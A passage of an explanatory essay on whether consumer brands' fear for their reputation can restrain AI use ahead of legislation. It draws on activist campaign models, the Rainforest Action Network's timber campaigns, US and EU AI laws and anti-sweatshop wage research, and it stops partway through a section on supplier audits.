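# Can consumer brands' fear for their reputation restrain the use of AI before laws do?

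## What would it mean for consumer brands to regulate AI?

A consumer brand is a company that sells to the public under a name people recognise and can avoid, such as a supermarket, a toy maker or a clothing label. Public pressure has at times pushed such companies, in clothing, food, toys and other trades, to set rules for themselves and their suppliers where the law was weak. These companies now use artificial intelligence to answer customers, sort job applications, create advertisements and make toys talk. Fear for their reputation might restrain those uses too, possibly before legislatures can.

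The idea depends on a brand's name being worth money. Shoppers cannot crash-test a child's car seat in the store, so they rely on the name on the box. People who trust the name buy again, and they often pay more than they would for the same seat without it. The brand keeps that extra income only as long as people trust it, and one scandal can damage that trust. A maker of unbranded screws who gets caught cheating can reopen under another name at little cost, but a brand that changed its name would lose the value of the old one.

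Reputational exposure is how much a company stands to lose in sales, staff, investment or political goodwill if the public links it to a harm. Fame alone does not create it. A water utility may be the best-known company in town and lose no customers after a scandal, because they cannot switch to another supplier. A firm that sells components to other firms can affect millions of people who have never heard of it. Exposure therefore depends on how easily people can see a harm, link it to a company and avoid that company, which may have little to do with how bad the harm is.

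Consumer brands can regulate AI only in a loose sense, by deciding what they do, buy and sell, since they cannot fine or prosecute anyone. This is usually called private governance, meaning rules that companies set and enforce on themselves or their suppliers without a legal duty to do so. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article about the United States, describes a wide range of such arrangements. The loosest are voluntary codes. In the strictest, organisations write enforceable rulebooks, audit suppliers or products against a written standard, and punish breaches by withdrawing membership, certification or market access. Self-regulation is the narrower case in which a company voluntarily limits its own conduct, whether from conviction or under pressure.

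### A shop with a bought-in chatbot

If a furniture chain buys a chatbot to answer questions about deliveries and returns, the software company that built or supplied the chatbot is the provider, and the chain is the deployer because it uses the chatbot in its own business.

The European Union's AI Act makes the same distinction. Article 3 defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service "under its own name or trademark". A deployer is an organisation that uses a system under its authority. So if the furniture chain commissions a chatbot and launches it under its own brand, it may become a provider, with heavier legal duties than a deployer.

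Customers do not distinguish between the company that deploys a chatbot and the company that built it. If a retail chain's chatbot gives dangerous advice about fixing a bookcase to a wall, the chain's name goes in the headline because its logo is at the top of the chat window, even though nobody at the chain wrote any of the software. The deployer has most of the reputational exposure, while the provider has most of the technical control. There may also be several providers. *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026) describes AI as increasingly the work of a stack of many parties. The chain's supplier may well rent the underlying language model from a much larger company that has never heard of the chain.

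### Three ways a brand could restrain AI

The most direct way for a brand to regulate AI is to limit its own use of it. The furniture chain could bar the chatbot from answering questions about injuries, pass every complaint to a person, or switch the chatbot off. The chain needs nobody's permission and could act in an afternoon. But the limit applies only to the chain's own business, and the provider still sells the same chatbot to everyone else.

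A brand can also set terms for its AI supplier. The chain might refuse to sign unless the provider agrees not to train models on customers' conversations, to report faults within a few days and to allow an audit. These terms can affect more than the brand's own use of AI, because a provider that changes its product for one customer may find it cheaper to change it for all of them. The brand's influence depends on its bargaining power. A retailer that brings in a large part of a small vendor's income can dictate terms, but the same retailer will probably get the standard contract from a company that sells a model to millions of users.

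The remaining way is to put pressure on other companies, which a brand can do even if it uses no AI itself. A retailer can stop selling another company's product, and an advertiser can pull its spending from another company's platform. A toy shop that stops stocking a talking bear, for example, restrains the bear's maker. The pressure is strongest when the maker has few other ways to reach buyers. If parents can order the bear from the maker's website, the shop gives up a sale while the maker loses only a convenient place to sell.

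### Four tests of whether anything changed

Companies announce a great deal about AI, so it helps to fix in advance what would count as restraint. Four tests do most of the work:

- Did a practice change? The company has to do something differently, such as removing a feature, rewriting a contract or clearing a shelf.
- Could outsiders check it? Someone with no stake in the answer, such as a journalist, an auditor or a customer, needs a way to find out whether the change is real.
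- Did the change last? A feature that comes back under a new name six months later, when the press has moved on, was a pause.
- Did competitors follow? If one chain drops a chatbot and its rivals keep theirs, the public meets nearly as much of the risk as before.

A press statement declaring that the furniture chain is committed to responsible AI doesn't change how its chatbot behaves. The statement contains no measurable promise that outsiders could check. It starts nothing that could last, and competitors can copy only its wording. A statement that the chain has removed the chatbot from its website is worth more, but only because of the removal, which anyone can confirm by visiting the site.

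Some ways of restraining AI are easier for outsiders to check than others. Customers can see when a retailer has pulled a product from its shelves, but a retailer's contract with its AI vendor is usually confidential, and so is a decision to stop scoring job applicants with software. A brand may be doing the most to restrain AI in ways the public can hardly see, but it can also falsely claim to be doing so.

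The tests do not cover a company's motive. A company may drop an AI system because it feared for its reputation, because the system cost too much or because the system worked badly, and the company's own explanation is weak evidence. Attributing the change to reputation requires stronger evidence, such as a public outcry shortly before the decision and no other event that explains the timing.

### What "before the law" means in December 2026

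AI laws are being passed piecemeal, and the first ones are mostly not about consumer brands. When New York's governor signed the state's AI safety law in December 2025, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) described New York and California as setting the de facto national rules while Congress struggled to agree on any. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that aimed to override state AI laws.

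California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). It covers companies that train "frontier models", the most powerful general-purpose systems, which the law defines as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires covered companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. All covered companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, a threshold far above the harm done by a chatbot that misleads a customer about a refund.

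New York's RAISE Act follows the same plan and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). It shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The act gives private citizens no right to sue. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that registration had opened for large developers and that the attorney general had set up a unit to enforce the law.

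Neither statute puts any duty on the furniture chain. *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, by the law firm Falcon Rappaport & Berkman, describes the likely effect on businesses in New York as indirect at most, through closer checks on their vendors. That could help a brand that wants to set terms for its supplier, because it can now ask a large developer for documents the developer already has to produce. Some state laws come closer to regulating the companies that deploy AI. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) lists a 2024 Colorado act on consumer protection in dealings with AI systems and a Utah act from the same year. Some states have since passed laws on chatbots in toys.

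The European Union's AI Act does bind deployers, but its most important part, the strict duties for "high-risk" systems, has been delayed. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them after delays in writing the technical standards companies need to comply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* lists toys among those products. A retailer that sorts job applications with AI in Europe therefore has another year before the high-risk rules apply, and a maker of AI toys has more than a year and a half.

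Other parts of the Act already apply. The Act has banned certain practices since February 2025. Since August 2026 it has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Since 2 December 2026 it has also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

Older laws fill part of the gap in both the US and Europe. Mueller and Yoo point out that American firms that use software to make hiring, housing or lending decisions must still obey the laws against discrimination, and that a firm whose careless use of AI injures someone can face a claim for negligence or a defective product. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair and deceptive conduct and has already brought cases against companies that misrepresented what their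 AI could do. A press statement can therefore have legal consequences even if the company changes nothing in practice. For example, a chain that falsely told customers it audited its chatbot would risk a deception case. The new statutes leave these older laws in force. The RAISE Act, in the text published by the New York State Senate, adds its duties to those under other law.

So general law already applies to every brand. But it mostly works once an injured person has found a lawyer and can prove what the software did, and Mueller and Yoo concede that courts are adapting it to AI slowly and imperfectly. Brands have room to regulate AI before harm occurs, and to restrict lawful conduct that customers would object to if they knew about it.

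### How brand pressure differs from technical standards

Voluntary technical standards are another way to govern AI without statutes, and people easily confuse them with brand pressure. A standard is an agreed specification for building, testing or managing something. A committee of engineers, companies and sometimes public-interest groups writes it, and anyone may adopt it. Wi-Fi is a familiar example. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission have issued dozens of AI standards through a joint committee since 2017. Mueller and Yoo argue for relying on such standards, though they don't claim that standards are ideal. They say that regulators lack the expertise and speed to write good technical rules for AI, and that a fair comparison is with regulation as it exists, including its faults. They also distinguish standards from the lists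 of principles that critics dismiss as "ethics washing", arguing that an outsider can verify whether a company meets a specification.

A standard gives outsiders something to check and competitors a text they can adopt, which a brand's own rule usually doesn't. But brand pressure can work faster and gives companies more reason to act. A company can pull a product within days of a scandal, while a standards committee may need years. Companies also have little reason to adopt a standard that costs money without helping sales, as Mueller and Yoo acknowledge for standards against algorithmic bias.

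Part of their answer is that the threat of legislation may lead companies to accept a voluntary rule to head off a stricter law, which is known as preemption. Another part is reputation. They imagine an industry that moves to a lenient standards body while academics and civil society groups stay behind and write a tougher standard. They argue that companies choosing the lenient standard would risk "immense public backlash". The scenario is hypothetical, and they support it with theories of legitimacy, not with a case in which an AI company suffered such a backlash. It also assumes that the public would notice, but few people buying a sofa would know that there were two standards or which one the shop's chatbot met.

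Yet reputation is often the only force available. The Federation of American Scientists notes that companies face no enforceable penalty for deviating from a voluntary federal framework for assessing AI risks, so officially only reputation and public scrutiny can make them follow through. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives or Obligations* reports that American states increasingly point companies to voluntary frameworks, and that whether a company followed one can affect a finding of negligence or supply a legal defence. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to care about a standard, but its customers will care only if a campaign tells them what the company is doing and why they should mind.

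## Why would a company give in to a campaign?

Campaigners who want a company to change make a demand, promise a reward if the company agrees and threaten harm if it refuses. *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2005) presents a mathematical model of this approach. The paper is about private politics, meaning attempts to change company behaviour by putting pressure on companies rather than going through legislatures, agencies or courts. Many of its examples come from the Rainforest Action Network (RAN), an environmental group in San Francisco. RAN's executive director, Michael Brune, said the group targeted companies because they were "more responsive to public opinion than certain legislatures were".

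### What the company weighs

Suppose campaigners demand that the furniture chain have staff check every answer its chatbot gives about fixing furniture to walls. The chain earns $10 million a year, and the checks would cost $3 million. The campaigners' praise would be worth $0.5 million, and their bad publicity would cost $2 million. The chain would be left with $7.5 million if it agreed and $8 million if it refused, so it refuses. If the bad publicity would cost $3 million instead, refusing would leave only $7 million, so the chain agrees. Its decision need not reflect whether it thinks the chatbot is safe.

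Baron and Diermeier write the same comparison as a condition. The company concedes only if

π(x) + r ≥ π(x₀) − h

- x₀ is the company's current practice, and x is the stricter practice the campaigners demand.
- π is the company's profit under a given practice. It falls as the practice gets stricter.
- r is the value of the reward to the company, such as public praise, a seal of approval or a promise to leave it alone.
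- h is the harm it suffers if it refuses, such as protests, bad press or trouble recruiting staff.

The campaigners do not know whether the target will consider their offer, because some companies refuse on principle, even when accepting would leave them better off. Here p is the chance that the target is responsive, meaning that it will weigh the offer and accept if the condition holds.

To get definite answers, Baron and Diermeier work through an example with four more quantities. Each unit of improvement is worth γ (gamma) to the campaigners and costs the company η (eta) in profit. A reward of size r costs the campaigners αr² and harm of size h costs them βh², where α (alpha) and β (beta) set how expensive each is to deliver. A threat twice as large therefore costs four times as much to carry out. The campaigners pay for the reward only if the company agrees, and for the harm only if it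 refuses.

The campaigners then raise their demand until the company is only just willing to accept it. Their best choice is to offer a reward of r = γ/(2ηα) and threaten a harm of h = pγ/(2ηβ(1 − p)). The demand then exceeds current practice by (r + h)/η. The figures below are not in any currency, so only the comparisons between them matter.

| Case | Reward | Harm | Rise in demand | Company's loss | Campaigners' gain |
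|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5, all other values 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| p = 0.8 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| p = 0.5, η = 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| p = 0.5, β = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.38 |

In the top row, conceding costs the company 1 and earns it a reward of 0.5, so it ends up 0.5 worse off, the same as if it had refused. Either way it would have been better off without the campaign, which is why Baron and Diermeier describe a campaign as "similar to extortion". The comparison is about the mechanism, whatever the merits of the cause, since the same arithmetic would apply to a foolish demand.

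A reputation for giving in attracts harsher campaigns. Campaigners have to carry out a threat only if the company refuses, so they risk little by making a frightening threat against a company that will probably agree. When p, the probability that the company gives in, rises to 0.8, the company faces four times the threat and two and a half times the demand.

Doubling η, the cost of conceding, cuts the campaigners' demand to a quarter. Each unit of change takes twice the pressure, and campaigners apply half as much pressure because it achieves less. A furniture chain can switch off a chatbot and lose little, but a company whose only product is a talking bear would lose its business if the bear stopped talking. On this reasoning, campaigners should win a lot from the chain and little from the bear's maker, even if the bear is more dangerous.

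The bottom row halves β, which makes harm easier to inflict, and threats and demands both grow. Baron and Diermeier suggest that the internet has lowered β by letting campaigners alert and organise people at low cost.

Campaigns contain far more threats than rewards. One of several reasons in the model is that rewards are hard to deliver. RAN did not believe that its praise would increase a company's sales, or that rivals would change in the hope of being praised.

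### Moving early or fighting back

A company that expects a campaign can change its practices in advance. In the top row of the table, a change of 0.25 is enough to make a campaign not worth launching, although the campaigners would have demanded 1. The company would go as far as 0.5, so it is willing to make the smaller change. To outsiders, this self-regulation under pressure can look the same as a change made from conviction.

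The bargain works only if the campaigners keep their side of it. If they accept the early change and launch the campaign anyway, the company has gained nothing by moving first. Even a group that keeps its word cannot stop other groups from campaigning. Baron and Diermeier report that after Starbucks accommodated moderate groups, more radical ones targeted it.

When campaigners can afford to target only one of two companies, the companies compete to look better than each other by offering changes. Baron and Diermeier state that each then goes further than a campaign would have demanded, but in the example their formula has each company moving by only 0.5, against a demand of 1. Still, both companies are certain to change, whereas a campaign would have had an even chance of changing one. This is one way competitors might follow without anyone having campaigned against them.

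Companies have reason to dislike this bidding, and one way to avoid it is to agree on a common rule. The American forest industry set up its own forestry standard, and more than 90 percent of its trade association's members joined. While RAN was campaigning against the banks that financed damaging projects, Citigroup and three other banks wrote the Equator Principles, a shared code for project lending. Baron and Diermeier's model leaves out governments, but the economists Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad later added a regulator to this kind of contest.

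A company can also fight. In the model, the campaign then succeeds with probability θh/(θh + f), where f is how hard the company fights and θ (theta) is how much the public supports the cause, so the company is less likely to win when public support is high. A company will fight if it expects that giving in would bring further demands. If it trusts its opponents not to demand more, and is responsive, it settles at once. The banks that RAN targeted did both. Citigroup held out for three years and JP Morgan Chase for one, while Bank of America conceded immediately.

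### From the copy shop to the forest

Few people knew the names of the timber companies logging ancient forests or bought anything directly from them, which made it difficult for RAN to campaign against those companies. It instead used a market campaign, which targets a well-known customer of the company whose conduct is at issue.

RAN started with Kinko's, a chain of copy shops. Kinko's decided that the demand fitted its own environmental policies and quickly promised to stop buying products made from old-growth timber, which comes from forests of very old trees. Conceding was easy for Kinko's because a copy shop can change its paper supplier without changing its business.

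Home Depot, the largest American chain of home improvement stores, had more to lose. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Rainforest Action Network gets Home Depot to stop buying old growth wood*, protesters chose it partly because it had broken a promise it made to them a year earlier. Benac's *Rainforest Radicals* (2026) describes a week of protests in October 1998 at seventy or more of its stores in the United States and Canada. A Home Depot employee had phoned the Rainforest Action Network with the codes for the stores' loudspeakers. Shoppers in Philadelphia then heard a polite voice over the speakers inviting them to see the mahogany doors in aisle seven and learn how the store was destroying the Amazon.

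Home Depot gave in the following year. It controlled close to 10 percent of the world's lumber market, according to Herrera in *RAN30*, RAN's own account of its history. Benac writes that its competitor Lowe's phoned RAN the day after Home Depot gave in to make a deal. RAN had already prepared advertisements for Lowe's customers, many of them women, who made most decisions about home remodelling according to RAN's data. The threat was enough to make Lowe's agree before RAN published any of the advertisements, so RAN paid only for preparing them.

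That left the timber company Boise Cascade, which Shaw's *From Worst to First* (2003) describes as the largest logger of public land in the United States at the time. Boise fought back by urging major donors to the Rainforest Action Network (RAN) to stop giving, and its allies asked the tax authorities to revoke RAN's non-profit status. The authorities declined, and Jennifer Krill, a RAN campaigner, thought the letters to donors had, if anything, brought in more money. But RAN's attacks on Boise's image won little from the company either. In March 2002 Boise published a new policy on old-growth logging in the United States, which RAN rejected because it did not cover Boise's suppliers or its business abroad.

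RAN and its allies then targeted Boise's customers. Kinko's, Levi Strauss, Patagonia and L.L. Bean began cancelling contracts. Students at more than 100 colleges urged their schools to do the same, and in spring 2003 Boise lost the University of Texas at Austin as a customer. That September the company announced that it would stop logging old-growth forests in the United States from 2004 and favor independently certified suppliers. Reuters' *Boise Cascade to stop purchase of old-growth wood* (2003) reported that Boise would also stop buying wood from endangered forests abroad as they were identified, and that RAN had written to 12 other American companies.

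RAN's staff attribute Boise's policy to the lost customers, though they have an interest in showing that their tactics worked. Boise's spokesman called the policy the latest incremental improvement in a long record. The timing supports RAN's account, since Boise held out through two years of public attacks and made the full commitment only after it had started losing contracts.

RAN did not call any of this a boycott. *Turning Conflict into Cooperation* (Asmus, Cauley and Maroney, 2006) describes RAN's earlier consumer boycott of Mitsubishi companies. But Baron and Diermeier report that RAN came to think it too difficult to show a target that a campaign had hurt its sales. A company facing a boycott can publish healthy sales figures and declare the campaign a failure, but damage to its reputation is harder to disprove. Research on other campaigns gives some support to RAN's view. King (2011)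 studied American boycotts between 1990 and 2005 and found that the initial fall in a company's share price depended more on the company than on the movement against it, while the amount of national press coverage depended on both. Campaigners can therefore influence press coverage more than the share price.

Boise's case complicates this, because the company seems to have given in over lost sales. But its customers were large organisations with contracts. When such a customer cancels, the supplier knows who cancelled, when, why and how much the contract was worth, whereas it has no such record of shoppers who switch to another brand of plank.

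Boise's promise soon led to a dispute. In September 2005 the company was logging, or about to log, burnt areas of two national forests in Oregon and Washington. According to HeraldNet's *Activists, Boise Cascade at odds over old growth* (2005), environmental groups accused it of breaking its word. Boise replied that the commitment still stood and that these were not old-growth forests. Forestry experts told reporters that "old growth" was hard to define, and Boise and the groups agreed to study definitions together. Even outsiders who saw the logging could not tell whether Boise had kept its promise. Customers would have the same problem with a company's promise to keep its chatbot "safe".

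RAN knew about this problem, so it trained volunteers to walk the aisles at Home Depot and recognise old-growth lumber by eye. It also asked the companies it targeted to sign legally enforceable agreements, but none would.

### Which companies campaigners choose

A Rainforest Action Network (RAN) campaign typically lasted three to five years and cost about $1 million a year. The group ran no more than three at once, so choosing targets was a large part of its strategy. When RAN wanted an American carmaker to cut emissions, it chose Ford over General Motors, although General Motors had opposed climate measures more strongly. Ford sold its cars mainly under one name, while General Motors sold under many brands. Ford's chairman also had a record of supporting environmental causes, which suggested that the company was more likely to give in.

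The sociologists Tim Bartley and Curtis Child tested whether activists' choice of targets follows a pattern. They followed 151 large American clothing, textile and footwear companies from 1993 to 2000, using trade journals to record which ones anti-sweatshop activists targeted. About a quarter were targeted at least once. Ohio State University's *Study Finds Why Some Firms are “Named and Shamed” by Activists* (2014) reports that activists tended to target companies that were large, had prominent brands or had a good business reputation. A company with all of these was almost certain to be a target. Among companies of similar size, heavy investment in advertising or branding more than doubled the odds of being targeted, and a good business reputation multiplied them by nearly two and a half.

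A company's guilt explains much less about whether activists targeted it. Bartley said that nearly all the large clothing companies of the time could credibly be accused of benefiting from sweatshops. Companies that relied heavily on foreign factories were not necessarily more likely to attract a campaign. The sportswear maker Tultex bought shirts from a dark, cramped factory in Mexico, much like a nearby one that made jeans for Liz Claiborne. Activists pursued Liz Claiborne over its suppliers but left Tultex alone.

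A large company is a useful target because it can dictate terms to its suppliers, so one concession reaches many factories. A famous one also gives campaigners a reputation to damage and reporters a reason to write. Brayden King, a management scholar at Northwestern University, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that "sometimes the worst companies are ignored" if they have invested little in their brand. The most likely targets were companies such as Nike, which designed and advertised its products but left the manufacturing to others. The nearest equivalent in AI is a company that puts its own name on a model it rents from another company.

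Baron and Diermeier expect companies that look likely to give in to attract campaigns, and they cite Starbucks, which had advertised its social conscience. But in the clothing study, companies on an index of socially responsible firms were no more likely to be targeted once size and fame were taken into account. Such an index may be a poor sign of willingness to give in, or that willingness may matter less than campaigners think.

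Some industries escape shaming campaigns altogether. Bloomfield (2014), in *Shame campaigns and environmental justice*, argues that a campaign needs a branded company somewhere in the supply chain and a product that shoppers can see and do without, and that it helps if there are substitutes. He describes a campaign against destructive gold mining that concentrated on jewellers in the United States because the organisers thought American shoppers would be easier to mobilise, even though people in China and India buy far more gold jewellery.

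### News coverage as the threat

Much of the harm a campaign does to a company comes through the news. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, asked whether news coverage alone, with no regulator, could make AI developers choose safety.

The game has two populations, developers and users. A developer makes either a safe product, at extra cost, or an unsafe one, and earns money whenever someone adopts it. Users gain from a safe product and lose more from an unsafe one, but they cannot tell the two apart. They can adopt everything, adopt nothing or follow a news outlet. Careful outlets investigate developers and judge them correctly with probability q, but following them takes time or money. Following careless outlets takes neither, but they are right only half the time. Over many rounds, developers and users copy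 the strategies that give the best results.

Only users who follow careful outlets give a developer a reason to be safe, because everyone else treats safe and unsafe products alike. Let s be the share of users who follow careful outlets, q the share of the time those outlets are right, b the developer's income from one adoption and c the extra cost of safety. In the game, safety is worth its cost to the developer when s × (2q − 1) × b is greater than c. If b is 0.4, c is 0.1 and outlets are right 90 percent of the time, about 31 percent of users must follow careful outlets. If c is 0.2, the share rises to about 63 percent. If outlets are right only half the time, the left side is zero and safety isn't worth its cost, however many users follow them.

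In the simulations, safe development broke down if news was too unreliable, if following it cost users too much or if safety cost developers too much. Even in good conditions, safety rose and fell in cycles. Once most products were safe, users stopped paying for careful news and adopted every product. Unsafe developers then moved in to exploit them, which made careful news worth paying for again.

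The outcome also depended on the starting mix of strategies. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues ran the game from more than a million starting mixes, and 38.6 percent collapsed, with every developer making unsafe products and nobody using them. In one setting, the population kept cycling if half the developers started out safe but collapsed if only 45 percent did. When players sometimes tried a strategy at random, the population could recover from a collapse.

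The study concludes that the media can be a powerful soft regulator. That holds within its game, but the payoffs are values the authors chose, and nobody has measured them in a real market. The study also notes that the game covers only harm to the person using the product, which leaves out a job applicant whom a biased system rejects or an artist whose work a developer copies. Each user follows a single outlet, and no outlet is biased. Careful outlets in the game judge every developer, while real reporters, like campaigners, have limited budgets and prefer famous names, a difference that matters for consumer brands. *Trust or Check?* (2026), a related study, adds some realism by modeling users who deal with the same developer repeatedly and choose how often to check its products.

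### When the threat is weak

Reputational exposure depends on harm being visible and traceable, and both models assume that it is. They also assume that punishment is easy for the public and damaging to the company. Campaigners can influence each of these conditions, but only to a limited extent.

The harm from timber was hard to see and to blame on a company, since a sheet of paper does not show which forest it came from. Rainforest Action Network (RAN) could still trace the wood, because logging happens in the open and a trained volunteer can recognise old-growth lumber on a shelf. AI use is often harder to trace. Anyone can photograph a chatbot's bad answer, but the public does not see software rank insurance claims.

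A campaign is easiest for the public to support when it has one target and people have a ready substitute. Drivers can easily avoid one brand of petrol, but few can avoid petrol altogether. People can also switch cosmetics more easily than medicines. Baron and Diermeier cite research on the animal rights group PETA, whose campaigns against animal testing succeeded with cosmetics companies and failed with pharmaceutical ones.

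Chatbot apps, like lipsticks, are easy for consumers to switch. American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 percent in a single day on 28 February 2026, after OpenAI made a deal with the US Department of War (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). Claude, a rival chatbot whose maker Anthropic had refused such a partnership, went to the top of Apple's American app chart. An Instagram account called "quitGPT" gained about 10,000 followers, by its operator's count (Axios, 2026, *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*). According to the protest website Resist and Unsubscribe, the QuitGPT organisers believe that the most effective boycotts in history were "narrow and easy".

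Deleting ChatGPT was certainly easy, but that may also limit the damage. Many people use it without paying, and OpenAI loses no subscription revenue when they delete the app. The 295 percent jump in deletions also means little unless we know how many people delete the app on an ordinary day. Measuring the harm from an AI scandal requires sales and share-price data.

Consumer pressure is poorly suited to restraining hiring software. An applicant rejected by the software may never learn that a machine was involved, and has no way to find out who built it. Even a well-informed applicant would find it hard to punish the employer, since refusing to deal with it means giving up the chance of a job.

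## What did campaigns change in clothing and shoe factories?

In the early 1990s, when reporters asked Nike about low pay and abuse where its shoes were made, in Indonesia and other poor countries, the company rejected responsibility, saying it did not own the factories. Elliott and Freeman (2004) recount in *White Hats or Don Quixotes?* that Nike later improved conditions to blunt continuing criticism.

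Much of the criticism of Nike started with Jeff Ballinger, an American labour activist who had studied the company's Indonesian workers on US government grants. He published an article in Harper's magazine in 1992, CBS television followed in 1993, and the New York Times, The Economist and others criticised Nike in 1994. In November 1997, somebody leaked a report that Nike had commissioned from the accountants Ernst & Young on a contractor's factory in Vietnam. The accountants had found harmful chemicals in the air in parts of the plant at up to 177 times the legal limit.

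Phil Knight, Nike's co-founder and chief executive, gave way in May 1998. He told the National Press Club in Washington that Nike's products had become "synonymous with slave wages, forced overtime and arbitrary abuse". He promised that contractors would hire nobody under 18 to make shoes or under 16 to make clothes, and that shoe factories would meet American standards for clean air. He also promised that outside groups would take part in monitoring and that workers would get more schooling and small loans. He did not promise higher wages.

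Higher wages would not have cost Nike much. By the company's own figure, factory labour made up about 4 percent of the price of a $90 shoe in 1998, or some $3.60. In Baron and Diermeier's model, campaigners can demand a lot from a company that can concede at so little cost. Most of Nike's customers kept buying while it made its concessions, and Harrison and Scorse (2005) report in *Improving the Conditions of Workers?* that its share of the world footwear market grew by almost half during the 1990s.

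Surveys suggest why the company worried anyway. In 1999, Elliott and Freeman asked a small random sample of Americans about a $10 T-shirt. Nearly two-thirds said they would not buy it at any price if workers had made it in poor conditions, but on average people said they would pay only $1.83 more to know that conditions were good. People may well overstate in a telephone survey how ethically they shop. Still, these answers imply that a company can lose heavily from a bad reputation and earn little from a good one. It therefore has a strong motive to stop bad publicity, and improving factories is only one way to do that. Reebok, for example, created an award for human rights activists. Critics said the company had done little for its own factory workers, but activists pursued it less aggressively than they pursued Nike.

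### Did Indonesian workers earn more?

The economists Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse measured how the campaigns affected workers in Indonesia. Indonesian law required manufacturers to answer a detailed yearly survey, so the two could follow wages at nearly all of them from 1990 to 1996. They stopped in 1996 because a currency crisis disrupted the whole economy the next year.

They used difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups changed over the same years. If only one group faced a campaign, and both would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the difference between their changes is the campaign's effect. Activists targeted the textile, clothing and footwear industries. The table gives the average yearly pay of unskilled workers in 1996 dollars.

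| Type of plant | Industry | 1990 | 1996 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exporting | Textiles, clothing, footwear | $623 | $886 | $263 |
| Exporting | Other | $824 | $905 | $81 |
| Foreign-owned | Textiles, clothing, footwear | $756 | $967 | $211 |
| Foreign-owned | Other | $1,517 | $1,618 | $101 |
| Domestic | Textiles, clothing, footwear | $459 | $613 | $154 |
| Domestic | Other | $483 | $661 | $178 |

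Among exporters, pay rose by $182 more in the industries that activists targeted than in the others. Among foreign-owned plants, the gap was $110, though chance could explain it. Domestic plants had no famous foreign brand whose reputation campaigners could damage, and pay there rose slightly less in the targeted industries than elsewhere.

These comparisons could mislead, because the Indonesian government more than doubled the real minimum wage in the same years. A higher minimum wage raises pay most at the plants that pay least, and clothing and shoe plants paid less than other exporters. The minimum wage applied to every plant, while activists and reporters concentrated on the districts where contractors for Nike, Reebok and Adidas had their factories. To separate the effect of the campaigns from that of the minimum wage, Harrison and Scorse compared foreign-owned and exporting plants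 in those districts with plants of the same kind and industry elsewhere. Real wages for unskilled workers rose 20 to 25 percent more at the plants in the targeted districts. The higher minimum wage accounted for a rise of about 25 percent throughout manufacturing. Skilled workers, whose pay was not at issue, got nothing extra from the campaigns.

Campaigners also helped raise the minimum wage. Between 1987 and 1995, American groups filed seven petitions asking the US government to withdraw Indonesia's low tariffs because of how it treated workers, and the Indonesian government responded mainly by raising the minimum wage. Harrison and Scorse (2004), in *Moving Up or Moving Out?*, an early draft of their research, therefore call their estimate a lower bound on what the movement achieved. But the gains that came through tariffs and a minimum wage law were the result of ordinary politics, so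 they are weak evidence of what brands will do when the law doesn't change.

*Multinationals and Anti-sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010), the final version of the research, confirms that the campaigns brought large real wage gains. Targeted plants earned lower profits and invested less, and the smaller ones were more likely to close, but the economists found no significant effect on total employment. *No Sweat?* (Mahmood and Powell, 2024), written by critics of the campaigns, estimates that the minimum wage did reduce employment, by 12 to 36 percent depending on the method.

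Makioka (2021), in *The impact of anti-sweatshop activism on employment*, disputes Harrison and Scorse's finding on jobs. He argues that the targeted plants differed from the plants they were compared with. He instead used a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of untargeted plants whose employment had followed the same path as the targeted plants' before the campaigns. Mahmood and Powell report that, by this comparison, activism cut employment in targeted plants by 29.8 percent. Makioka's figure includes jobs that disappeared because the campaigns made plants obey the minimum wage, whereas Harrison and Scorse subtract the effect of the minimum wage before they measure the campaigns. The difference matters a good deal because fewer than 40 percent of the country's domestic plants paid an average wage above the legal minimum in 1995. If the campaigns worked partly by making employers obey the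 law, the jobs lost that way should count among the campaigns' harms.

Some of the gains were also easy to lose. The Independent (2004) reported that Dae Joo, a supplier to Adidas and the backpack maker Jansport, was closing its Indonesian factory and moving the work to China. Campaigners accused the company of leaving to avoid the cost of decent conditions. Adidas and Jansport both had codes of conduct for suppliers.

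### How audits work and how they fail

A code of conduct is a list of things a supplier must do, such as pay the legal minimum, keep fire exits clear and employ no children. Levi Strauss wrote the first code on sweatshops after allegations about its suppliers on the Pacific island of Saipan, and Walmart followed after reports linked its products to child labour in Bangladesh. The brand makes the code a condition of its orders. An auditor spends a day or two at the factory, checking payroll and time cards, walking the floor and interviewing some workers. The factory gets a grade and a list of faults, and should in principle lose the orders if it does not fix them.

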